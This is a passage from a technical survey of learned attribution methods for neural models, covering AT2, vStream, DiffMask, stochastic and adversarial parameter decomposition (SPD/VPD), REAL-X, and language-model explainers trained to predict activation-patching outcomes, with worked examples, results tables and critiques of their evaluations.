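AT2 starts training with equal coefficients, which amounts to averaging the heads. That average gives A the highest score, 0.45, even though A matters least. The average's predictions have a correlation of 0.47 with the logits, so the loss is −0.47. Moving weight from head 2 to head 1 raises the correlation, which reaches exactly 1 when head 1 has a coefficient of 1 and head 2 has a coefficient of 0. AT2 can then use head 1's attention to score every sentence in a new prompt without any ablations.

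Coefficients of 10 and 0 would give the same loss as 1 and 0, so training doesn't favor either pair. Here, 10 and 0 give the true effect sizes, since keeping A, B or C raises the logit by 1, 6 or 3, respectively.

### How well AT2 works and when it pays

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained each AT2 predictor on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. They tested the predictors for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four news summary and question-answering datasets. They also tested AT2 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the sources included the model's intermediate reasoning.

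AT2 performed about as well as example-specific surrogates that used many ablations, on both LDS and top-5 drop (the effect of ablating the five highest-scoring sources). It consistently did better than gradients and plain attention averaging. Averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The same pattern had appeared in the ContextCite experiments on older versions of the two models, where averaging was close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poor on Phi-3-mini. So nobody can tell in advance whether averaging will work on a given model, and checking requires the same ablations that could train the coefficients.

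The comparison with gradients and plain averaging somewhat favours AT2, because AT2 is the only one of the three trained on the kind of random ablation used in the tests. The comparison with the surrogates is fairer, since they also learn from ablations, and do so on the response in question.

AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from a generic set of instructions as with coefficients learned from examples of the task itself. The coefficients also worked for sentences, although all the training used single tokens as sources. The formula makes that plausible, because a sentence's features are the sums of its tokens' features, so its score is the sum of their scores.

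Scoring a response took less than half the time of one forward pass on an A100 GPU, even though the program had to recompute the attention weights from saved hidden states. It had to do this because fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store these weights.

A surrogate with 32 ablations takes 32 passes per response and AT2 takes at most 0.5, so AT2 saves at least 31.5 passes per response and makes up for its 64,000 training passes within about 2,030 responses. Against a surrogate with 256 ablations, the largest in the comparison, AT2 breaks even within about 250 responses. Since generic training data works, those responses can come from any mixture of tasks, as long as the studied model stays the same.

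Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to improve answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with several passages, only two of which are needed. The model answered once from all the passages, AT2 scored each passage's influence on that answer, and the model answered again from the highest-scoring ones. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages with a 32-ablation surrogate or with average attention. The improvement is weak evidence that the scores are faithful, because a method that ranked passages by their relevance to the question could also improve the answers, even if it were wrong about which passages had influenced the first answer.

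Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two limits of attention as a feature. The scores are additive, so they miss interactions between sources. Attention also shapes the model's whole distribution over next tokens, while the label concerns only the token the model produced. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. After it writes "cat", a sentence about a dog could get a high positive score, although hiding that sentence would make "cat" more likely. The score would be negative only if the sentence drew attention mainly from heads with negative coefficients, and there is no reason for a head that collects evidence about animals to have a negative coefficient.

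### vStream: scoring image regions while the model reasons

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about an image. As the model writes its reasoning, the paper's system, vStream, shows which parts of the image each sentence depends on.

A separate vision model, DINOv3, first groups the image into 16 to 128 regions, such as an object, a block of text or part of a diagram. The effect of hiding region $R_k$ on a stretch of reasoning $S$ is the total fall in the log-probability of its tokens:

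$$\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{t \in S}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \text{ without } R_k,\, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The model reads the same earlier text $y_{<t}$ in both runs, so the label measures how much less likely the original words become. As in AT2, each head supplies one feature, the score is a linear function of these features, and training maximises the Pearson correlation over 32 random ablations per example. When the model finishes a sentence, a background process scores the regions while the model writes the next sentence.

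vStream averages attention over a region's tokens, while AT2 adds it up, so vStream gives two regions with the same average attention the same score even if one is ten times larger. Kang and colleagues also mark kept regions +1 and hidden regions −1, instead of 1 and 0, which they say captures the difference between them. By their own Lemma A.1, this choice doesn't affect the correlation, because it only doubles every prediction for an example and shifts it by a constant. The signs in the main text are also reversed. As written, they would give important regions negative scores, because the label is a fall in log-probability. The code in the appendix avoids this by marking the hidden regions instead.

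The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the network, and TAM multiplies each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head would carry from that token.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
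| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The other three models gave similar results, with vStream's LDS at 0.70 on each. vStream is therefore about as accurate as the best alternatives and more than 100 times faster than the two that pass gradients or relevance backwards. Actually ablating the regions gave an average LDS of 0.72 and an average top-5 drop of 1.02 over all models, compared with 0.70 and 1.00 for vStream, but took 71 times as long.

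TAM is a stronger baseline than the table suggests. It requires no training, yet it closes most of the gap between average attention and vStream. Kang and colleagues' formula uses only attention weights and the lengths of value vectors, both of which the ordinary run computes, so it is unclear why TAM takes 95 times as long as averaging attention. A faster implementation might remove much of vStream's advantage. One could also combine the two methods by training coefficients on TAM's products instead of on attention weights alone.

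Training used 2,000 examples and took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. Going by the reported times, vStream saves about 0.148 seconds per token compared with real ablation, so it recovers the training time after about 110,000 tokens, or 34 reasoning traces of 3,200 tokens each. That assumes someone wants the scores while the trace is being generated. Once a trace is complete, one run with a region hidden gives that region's effect on every token, so 50 regions take 50 runs. Compared with that method, vStream must score 1,280 traces to save the 64,000 runs used in training.

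Far fewer examples might be enough. With 1,000 examples, the predictor reached 95% of the performance it had with 10,000, and with 100 it reached 65%.

Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network hardly helped. The largest network, with 295,424 parameters instead of 1,152, raised R² from 0.65 to 0.67. This suggests that a more flexible formula could extract little extra information about these effects from attention weights. The result is weaker evidence about interactions between regions, because the network received the same 1,152 inputs, one per head, with no separate input for each region.

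### Why random scores reach 0.3

Random scores should have an LDS near zero. In *Traceprop* (2026), which applies the measure to training data, the random baseline scored −0.014. In the vStream experiments, the random baseline scored about 0.3 on all four models.

The likely reason is that the random scores were all positive. Hiding more regions generally does more damage, and adding up more positive scores gives a larger total, so even meaningless scores predict part of the outcome. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose each region has a fixed effect $e_k$, the effects add up, and each region is hidden with probability one half. If the scores are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, their expected correlation with the outcomes is roughly

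$$\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{mean}(e)}{\text{root mean square}(e)}.$$

If only one region in eight has an effect, and those effects are equal, this comes to 0.31. Giving every region the same score, which amounts to counting the hidden regions, would do slightly better, at 0.35. Average attention, at 0.40, is then barely better than counting.

This explanation assumes that the test hid random sets of regions. Kang and colleagues describe the LDS as a correlation "across regions", which could mean that the test hid one region at a time, but random scores would then have no such advantage. The 0.72 for real ablation also suggests that the test used sets, since exact single-region effects would have a correlation of 1 with themselves. Hiding the same number of regions in every set would remove the advantage and bring the random baseline to zero.

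The high baseline doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but it makes weak results look better. Kang and colleagues trained vStream on one kind of task and tested it on the others, and it usually kept 75% to 90% of its LDS. For example, a predictor trained on mathematics scored 0.54 on documents, which is 77% of the 0.70 reached by a predictor trained on documents. But random scores reach 0.32 there, so the mathematics predictor's gain over chance was 0.22, which is only 58% of the document predictor's 0.38. The share is similar on top-5 drop, where the random baseline is much lower. There the mathematics predictor scored 0.48, which is 62% of the document predictor's 0.78.

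Training on a mixture of all five tasks avoided most of this loss. Without retraining, the mixed predictor also reached an LDS of 0.67 on medical scans, compared with 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.29 for random scores. Varied training data therefore seems to matter more than data that exactly matches the intended use, which agrees with AT2's success with generic data.

### Good rankings without sizes

vStream's R² of 0.65 almost certainly describes the fit after the best possible rescaling of the predictions, so it doesn't show that vStream predicts the size of each effect. The model's correlation loss, like AT2's, doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. The reported correlation between predicted and measured effects is 0.81, and 0.81 squared is 0.66, which matches the R² apart from rounding.

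Kang and colleagues prove that the two are linked. If $z$ is the prediction and $\tilde\Delta$ the effect, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

$$\min_{\alpha,\,b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\Delta - \alpha z - b)^2\big] = 1 - \rho(z,\Delta)^2.$$

Maximising the correlation is thus the same as minimising the squared error when $\alpha$ and $b$ are free. Finding $\alpha$ and $b$ takes real ablations, and their values may differ between prompts because the loss compares ablations only within one example. A region that scores 2 on one image may therefore matter less than one that scores 1 on another.

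Their Proposition A.3 shows that training finds the right coefficients, up to scale, if the average effect is a linear function of the attention features. They say that this linearity is an assumption, and that only experiments can show how well it holds.

### Training only on correct answers

vStream learned only from traces that ended in a correct answer. Kang and colleagues made this choice so that the predictor would learn the attention patterns of successful reasoning, and they acknowledge that it may be less accurate on wrong answers. Their evaluation protocol lists the same filter before the test, so the main results probably describe correct answers too. AT2's training had no such filter.

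vStream predicts less well on incorrect reasoning traces, the ones people mostly care about when checking a model's reasoning. Its R² stays stable throughout correct traces, but on incorrect ones it falls after about the first fifth of the trace.

Kang and colleagues present this drop in R² as an early warning that the reasoning is going wrong. But calculating R² requires measuring the effects with the real ablations that vStream is supposed to avoid. The cause of the drop is also uncertain. The model may depend on the image in a less regular way when it goes wrong, or its attention patterns may differ from those in the predictor's training data. Training a second predictor on both correct and incorrect traces would help to separate these explanations.

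The same doubt applies to their study of how the scores change during reasoning. They treated the scores at each step as a point and traced the path between points. On Qwen3-VL, the paths of unsuccessful traces were twice as long as those of successful ones (0.006 against 0.003) and much less direct. How much a path wandered in the first 30% of the reasoning predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This signal is modest but real, and it needs no ablations. Kang and colleagues interpret the wandering as the model switching between hypotheses about the image. But if the predictor is less accurate on incorrect traces, some of the wandering could come from the predictor's errors.

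Their account of hallucination, where the model describes something that isn't in the image, is also inconsistent. In one experiment, the scores were slightly more concentrated on a few regions during hallucinations than during correct answers (0.228 against 0.209), and in a set of 2,000 image captions, those with more concentrated scores tended to contain more hallucinated objects. Yet the appendix describes the maps as often diffuse during hallucination and suggests using diffuseness to detect it. The measurements support using higher concentration as the signal instead.

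### Is attention an explanation?

Both systems rely on attention weights, a signal that many researchers distrust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarise the main objections. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that changing the weights often had little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention weights helped predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

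Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that AT2 uses attention as a feature, not as the explanation. Ablations define a source's influence, and training determines which heads' attention helps to predict it. A head whose attention is unrelated to influence should get a coefficient near zero. This is a good answer to the finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures, because it replaces a general argument about attention with a test on new prompts. AT2 passes that test, while plain averaging fails it.

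A linear predictor fitted on attention weights is a weaker answer to the finding that attention can change while the output stays the same. If the attention weights on a source change but its true effect does not, a fixed formula based on those weights will generally be wrong in at least one of the two cases, before or after the change. This may be rare on ordinary prompts, where nobody is tampering with the attention weights. It becomes a practical concern after fine-tuning, which could change where a head attends without changing what the model relies on. Checking the old coefficients would then require new ablations.

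The reply also doesn't show that the coefficients explain what the heads do. Suppose two heads always attend to the same tokens, but only one of them passes on information that affects the answer. Their features are identical, so coefficients of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½ all give the same predictions and the same loss. AT2 could perfectly predict the effect of hiding each sentence and still give the larger coefficient to the head that doesn't affect the answer. An experimenter would have to patch the heads to find out which one does.

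Attention from the response to a source also does not capture influence that passes through other tokens. A model might read a number from a chart early in its reasoning, write it down, and afterwards attend only to the written number. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a vision-language model relied on a police officer's cap. A method that counted only direct contributions to the answer ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the intermediate reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. The paper's direct scores use more than attention weights, but AT2 and vStream have the same limitation. If the response gives a source no attention, every feature is zero and so is the score, however much the source shaped the earlier reasoning.

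## Training a mask network that reads hidden states

A mask network reads hidden states, the activations that pass between the studied model's layers, from an ordinary run. It outputs a mask, in which 0 removes a component and 1 keeps it. The experimenter then reruns the studied model with the mask applied. The training loss is low if the studied model's output stays the same and the mask keeps few components, so training doesn't require a table of measured effects. Every training step includes a real ablation, as in FastSHAP, but here the mask network determines what to ablate.

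### Why the loss needs two terms

In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(M(x),\,M(x;z)\big) + \lambda\sum_i z_i\Big], \qquad z = g_\phi(h(x)).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the set of hidden states, $g_\phi$ is the mask network and $z$ is its mask. $M(x)$ is the studied model's ordinary output, $M(x;z)$ is its output with the mask applied, $D$ measures the difference between these two outputs, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping a component. The studied model's weights stay fixed, and gradients pass back through it to the mask network.

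Suppose heads A, B and C add 5, 1 and 0 to the output score, and $D$ is the squared change in the score. The table shows the loss for four masks.

| Heads kept | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | Mask size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| None | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Without a penalty on mask size, keeping everything is a perfect solution on every prompt, so the mask network can reach it without learning anything about the heads. With only the penalty, the best mask removes everything. With both terms, the best mask drops C, and it also drops B when λ is 2. B adds 1 to the score whatever λ is, so whether the mask keeps a component depends on the penalty as well as on the component's effect.

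### DiffMask: deciding from what the model has computed so far

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, a mask network that reads the hidden states of the model being studied. They built it to replace erasure, a search for the smallest part of an input that still gives the original output. Erasure can give misleading results, and it is slow because a text of 30 tokens has about a billion subsets.

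De Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that reads a string of digits and predicts whether it contains more 8s than 1s. When it does, exact search keeps only a single 8, since that 8 alone gives the same answer as the full string. But the network is more than 99% accurate on such questions, so it must have counted the other digits too. They call this hindsight bias, because someone who already has the answer can drop inputs that the network needed to reach it.

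DiffMask works as follows:

1. Run the studied model and save its hidden states up to a chosen layer.
2. For each token, give a small network the token's embedding and its hidden state at each of those layers. The network votes at every layer to keep or drop the token, and one vote to drop is enough.
3. Replace the embedding $x_i$ of each dropped token with a learned vector $b$, so that the new input is $\hat x_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$.
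4. Run the model on the new input and compare the two outputs.

The experimenter sets a limit $m$ on how far the output may move, instead of a penalty for keeping tokens. Training then solves

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\phi,\,b}\;\sum_x \Big[\text{number of tokens kept} + \lambda\,(D - m)\Big].$$

In this version, $\lambda$ multiplies the change in output. $\lambda$ rises while the change is above the limit and falls while it is below.

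A keep-or-drop decision has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the mask network's weights usually leaves every decision as it was. DiffMask therefore makes the decisions random during training. For each token, the small network outputs a number $\gamma$. The program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \gamma}{0.2}\right), \qquad z = \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.2),$$

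where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The second step turns every $s$ below one sixth into an exact zero, which removes the token completely. The chance of keeping at least part of the token is $\sigma(\gamma + 0.32)$, which is 16% for $\gamma = -2$, 58% for $\gamma = 0$ and 91% for $\gamma = 2$. This probability changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so gradient descent can lower it. After training, it serves as the token's score.

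To test the sampling method, De Cao and colleagues optimised the gates separately for each short sentence and compared the results with exact search. The method found an optimal mask for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, which estimates gradients from the losses of sampled masks.

The replacement vector is learned because a vector of zeros may encode something in the model. It resembles Li and Janson's optimal constant, but it is trained together with the masks. When De Cao and colleagues optimised both for one sentence at a time, the method removed every hidden state at every layer, because the replacement had adapted to that sentence and could produce the right output by itself. Sharing one vector across thousands of inputs avoids this, since it can't contain the answer to each of them.

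Sharing the mask network across inputs also limits hindsight bias. In the digit task, the embedding of an 8 doesn't depend on the question, so a mask network that reads only embeddings has to keep every digit. The hidden states one layer later do depend on the question, and DiffMask drops the digits that the question doesn't mention. It keeps all the 8s and 1s because the small mask network reads one digit's hidden state at a time and can't count. A more powerful mask network isn't always better, because one large enough to count the digits could go back to keeping a single 8.

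De Cao and colleagues could work out the correct scores for this task because the network's first layer only filters digits and its second only counts them. DiffMask's scores for hidden states diverged from the correct ones by an average of 0.00, while those of four other methods, including exact search, diverged by 0.18 to 0.27.

On real text, DiffMask masked 46% of the input tokens to a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, moved from 37.9% to 38.3%. In a 24-layer model that answers questions about a passage, the masks from the upper layers removed more than 95% of the tokens and left over 90% of the answers unchanged. The tokens DiffMask keeps are therefore enough to produce the answer. These results are weak evidence about the effect of removing other sets of tokens, since DiffMask trained on removing nearly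 the same sets as it removed in the test.

### Causal importance: a lower limit on the mask

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use a stricter test, in which the output has to survive many different removals. Their method, SPD, also learns what the components are. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

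Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in the incoming activation $a$ and adds a proportional amount of the direction $U_c$ to the outgoing activation. A loss term keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrix.

For every subcomponent, a very small neural network reads the single number $V_c \cdot a$ and outputs the subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1. The mask is then random:

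$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

The importance is the lowest value that the mask can take. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with 0 can lose any amount. The training loss measures the difference between the masked model's output and the original model's output, and adds a penalty, $\sum_c |g_c|^p$, for high importances. Without that penalty, setting every importance to 1 on every input would minimize the loss. Sampling one random mask per training step was enough.

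Random masks catch errors that a single fixed mask would miss. Suppose subcomponent A adds 5 to the score and B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tests only the mask it predicts would drop both. If SPD gives both an importance of 0, their random masks $m_A$ and $m_B$ rarely match, and the score changes by $5(m_A - m_B)$. The average squared change is 25/6, or about 4.2, which pushes both importances up.

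They may not reach 1, however. If both have importance $g$ and the penalty is $\lambda$ times their sum, the loss is

$$\frac{25}{6}(1-g)^2 + 2\lambda g,$$

which is smallest at $g = 1 - 0.24\lambda$. With λ = 1, both importances settle at 0.76, although nothing about the subcomponents makes 24% a safe amount to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same effect in practice: with too high a penalty, importances fell far below 1 and the masked model reproduced the output poorly. With too low a penalty, many subcomponents counted as important for a single input feature.

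Researchers tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew or could guess. One network compresses 40 input features into 10 dimensions, using one column of weights per feature. SPD found a subcomponent pointing in the same direction as each column, and the subcomponents' average length was within about 1% of the correct value. SPD's predecessor made them about 10% too short.

Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. As expected, SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function. The output matrix is a weaker test because the researchers weren't sure of the right answer beforehand. SPD's predecessor split it into about 100 parts, while SPD treated it as one block that is always active. The researchers judged SPD's version more accurate, partly because it reproduced the network's computations more cleanly. Results for networks with two or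 three such layers also varied with the random seed.

### What the number means

If a set of importances is correct, removing the subcomponents with an importance of 0, in any combination and by any amount, will leave the output nearly the same. The importances don't give the size of any single effect. The next table shows invented effects for four pairs of subcomponents and the importances that an ideal function would give them, ignoring the shrinkage caused by the penalty.

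| Pair | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Importance of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | −10 | −2 | −12 | 1 and 1 |
| They cancel | −5 | +5 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −6 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the first row, A's effect is five times as large as B's, but they have the same importance. In the third row, a subcomponent with no effect of its own can have an importance of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this case, noting that a network may repair itself after losing a subcomponent they would still call important. For ranking by effect size, it is therefore better to train a predictor on measured effects.

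Requiring every combination to be safe also removes part of the hindsight bias. Suppose the digits are 8, 8, 8, 1 and 1. Keeping one 8 and removing everything else preserves the answer, but removing only the other two 8s leaves 8, 1, 1 and reverses it. The smallest mask that is safe in every combination keeps all three 8s. It still drops both 1s, although the network counted them, so a component can have low importance even if the network used it.

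### From toy networks to a language model

SPD's tiny networks can't use context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If the two occurrences of "bank" have the same activation at some point in the model, a network that reads only that activation must give them the same importance, even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager".

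*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tiny networks with one large transformer. It reads the inputs to all the studied model's weight matrices, at every token, and outputs the importances of all subcomponents together. Because it can also use information from later layers and tokens, it lacks DiffMask's protection against hindsight. The paper's method, VPD, relies on stricter ablations instead.

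The studied model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Decomposing 24 of its matrices gave 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up being used. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each token.

The importance function's listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as in the model it explains. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the studied model had trained on, so fitting the importance function alone took roughly twice the compute of training the studied model. Once trained, the importance function uses about as much compute per prompt as eight forward passes of the studied model, far less than ablating thousands of subcomponents one by one.

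VPD's loss adds two main terms to SPD's. One is a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a subcomponent is important. This favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs into two that are each active less often.

The other uses adversarial ablation. Gradient ascent searches for the values of $r_c$ that damage the output most, and training then reduces that damage. Random ablation can miss these cases because it tests average damage. Suppose 500 unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to a score and another 500 each subtract 0.1. With all of them present, their contributions cancel out, but under random masks their total is typically about 0.9 away from zero. Removing only the 500 that subtract raises the score by 50.

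This example also shows why requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. The 1,000 contributions could be harmless noise, and someone editing a model is unlikely to remove that exact set by accident. When testing the decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for $r_c$ values that are shared by every text in a batch, so that they have to find removals that do damage across many texts.

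The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text under different masks. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that it needed to reach the same loss.

| Mask | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial ablation | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
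| Importances used directly as the mask | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only 205 of 10,000 subcomponents per token raises the loss by only 0.23, which is impressive compression. But removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents takes the model back to where it was after 12% of its training, so they are only approximately safe to remove.

Adversarial ablation did more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the masked model's output diverged from the original by 0.83. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160-step search had found sets of "unimportant" subcomponents whose removal made the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing.

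VPD did better than transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's feedforward blocks. The researchers trained transcoders to preserve the final output, some on inputs that included earlier transcoders' errors and some on clean inputs. Switching a transcoder to the other condition multiplied its added loss by 3 to 20, while VPD's added loss was between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. The best transcoders added less loss than VPD in the condition they had trained for, but they had partly learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of reproducing what each block does.

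The importances apply to one particular decomposition. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds, the directions in one run had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with their closest matches in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Studying attention heads would require training an importance function with the heads as components, which would be simpler because the components would be fixed from the start.

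### When the mask contains the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a serious flaw in methods that jointly train a selector network, which chooses which parts of an input to keep, and a classifier network, which predicts the answer from those parts. Because the selector sees the whole input, it can work out the answer and pass it to the classifier through its choice of parts.

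With handwritten digits, for example, the selector could keep pixel 3 for every image of a 3 and pixel 7 for every image of a 7. The classifier could then ignore the pixel's brightness and learn only which pixel goes with which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal under such a loss, and that the optimal selector keeps at most one feature if the input determines the answer and there are no more classes than features.

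L2X, an existing method of this type, behaved this way. It reached 96.0% accuracy on ten digits while keeping only one pixel per image. To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Random masks don't depend on the digit, so EVAL-X can't learn a code and has to use the visible pixels. Given L2X's chosen pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. A new classifier trained on L2X's own masks would not have revealed the problem, because it could learn the code too.

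Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector against a classifier that learns only from randomly masked inputs. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% with its own classifier and 86.7% with EVAL-X. They also had two radiologists rank four methods' explanations of chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method averaged 2.29.

DiffMask, SPD and VPD avoid the most direct form of this failure because the model that processes the masked input is the studied model, which was not trained with the selector. But DiffMask trains a replacement vector alongside the masks, and that vector did encode the answer when it had only one sentence to fit. SPD and VPD train the subcomponents alongside the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every training text has its own subcomponent, built to reproduce the right output for that text alone. Marking only that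 subcomponent as important would give a tiny mask and a perfect output without explaining anything about the model.

Random ablation makes such codes harder to use. In the one-pixel code for ten digits, if each of the nine unselected code pixels also stays on with probability one half, a classifier that uses only which pixels are on usually has several possible digits to choose from, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 20%. A longer code can restore the accuracy. If the selector keeps a block of ten pixels for each digit, the chance that any of the other nine blocks is fully on by accident is below 1%, so the classifier can nearly always identify the right block. Random ablation therefore increases the number of pixels the selector must keep tenfold, but it prevents the code only if the penalty on mask size is high enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

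Adversarial ablation also works against the longer code. The search can turn on the block for 7 when the image is a 3, and the block for 3 when the image is a 7, so both images end up with the same mask. In VPD, the same kind of search would turn on subcomponents specific to other texts and spoil the output.

The experiments suggest that VPD avoided the extreme case. When given between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it still used 6,500 to 7,000, whereas a method that was memorising texts would have used the extra ones. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the search, and VPD was robust to 20 steps but not to 160, so milder forms of encoding remain possible.

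Jethani and colleagues describe a second failure that neither kind of ablation fully fixes. A selector can drop a feature that only determines which other features matter. In their example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of dying. The selector can keep the scan or the X-ray and drop the blood test, because the choice between the two already reveals the test result. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time.

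A fixed studied model needs the feature itself, but only on some inputs. Suppose the model follows one rule when a feature is negative and another when it is zero or above, and the replacement value is zero. Whenever the feature is positive, replacing it with zero leaves the model on the same rule. The mask network can then safely drop the feature on those inputs. No random or adversarial mixture of the real value and zero will show that the feature mattered, but patching in a negative value from another input would.

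## Fine-tuning a language model to state what a patch would do

A language model can also serve as the predictor. It reads a question about a planned patch and writes the expected outcome, for example that the answer would change to "Italy". Li and colleagues call this predictor an explainer. In their main experiments, the explainer starts as a copy of the studied model. Training changes only the copy, so the patching effects it must predict stay fixed.

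### Putting an activation into a question

Suppose the planned patch replaces the activations at "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" with those at "Rome" in the contrasting prompt, throughout the first quarter of the layers. The prediction takes four steps:

1. Run the studied model on the Rome prompt and average the residual stream at "Rome" over the chosen layers. This gives a single vector, $v$.
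2. Write a question that contains the text "Paris is the capital of", the token and layers to patch, and an empty slot for $v$.
3. Put $v$ in the slot. A language model normally looks up a vector for each token before its first layer, and here $v$ takes the place of one of those vectors.
4. Let the explainer write its answer, either that the most likely output would change to "Italy" or that it would remain unchanged from "France".

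The training loss is the usual one for language models, which is low when the explainer gives each word of the correct sentence a high probability. The question leaves out the contrasting prompt, so $v$ is the explainer's only source of information about Rome. It also leaves out the studied model's ordinary answer, so the explainer has to supply "France" itself when it predicts no change.

The prompt pairs came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. Li and colleagues added to both prompts in a pair the same list of possible answers, such as France, Spain, the UK, Italy, Egypt and "unknown". They then patched every token in each of four blocks of layers. Each block had eight layers in Llama-3.1-8B and nine in Qwen3-8B.

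Most patches left the answer unchanged, but patches at some combinations of token and block always changed it. An explainer could have scored well by memorising those combinations, so Li and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases and limited how often any one combination appeared.

This left 13,454 training cases for Llama-3.1-8B, and the answer changed in 52% of them. However, the cases were not balanced within each combination. The next table gives the share of changed answers for each one, calculated from the paper's counts.

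| Patched token | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 | Layers 25–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject | 92% | 82% | 74% | 36% |
| Relation ("is the capital of") | 53% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Original answer in the list | 70% | 96% | 50% | 11% |
| Any other answer in the list | 32% | 24% | 62% | 55% |

### How well the explainers did

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own patching outcomes and each other's. Exact match counts a prediction as correct only if the whole sentence is right. Has-changed F1 measures only whether the model correctly predicts that the answer changes or stays the same. It averages the scores for "changed" and "unchanged", so always predicting the same outcome would score about 33. Content match checks only the predicted answer after the patch.

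| Studied model | Explainer | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained without $v$ | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
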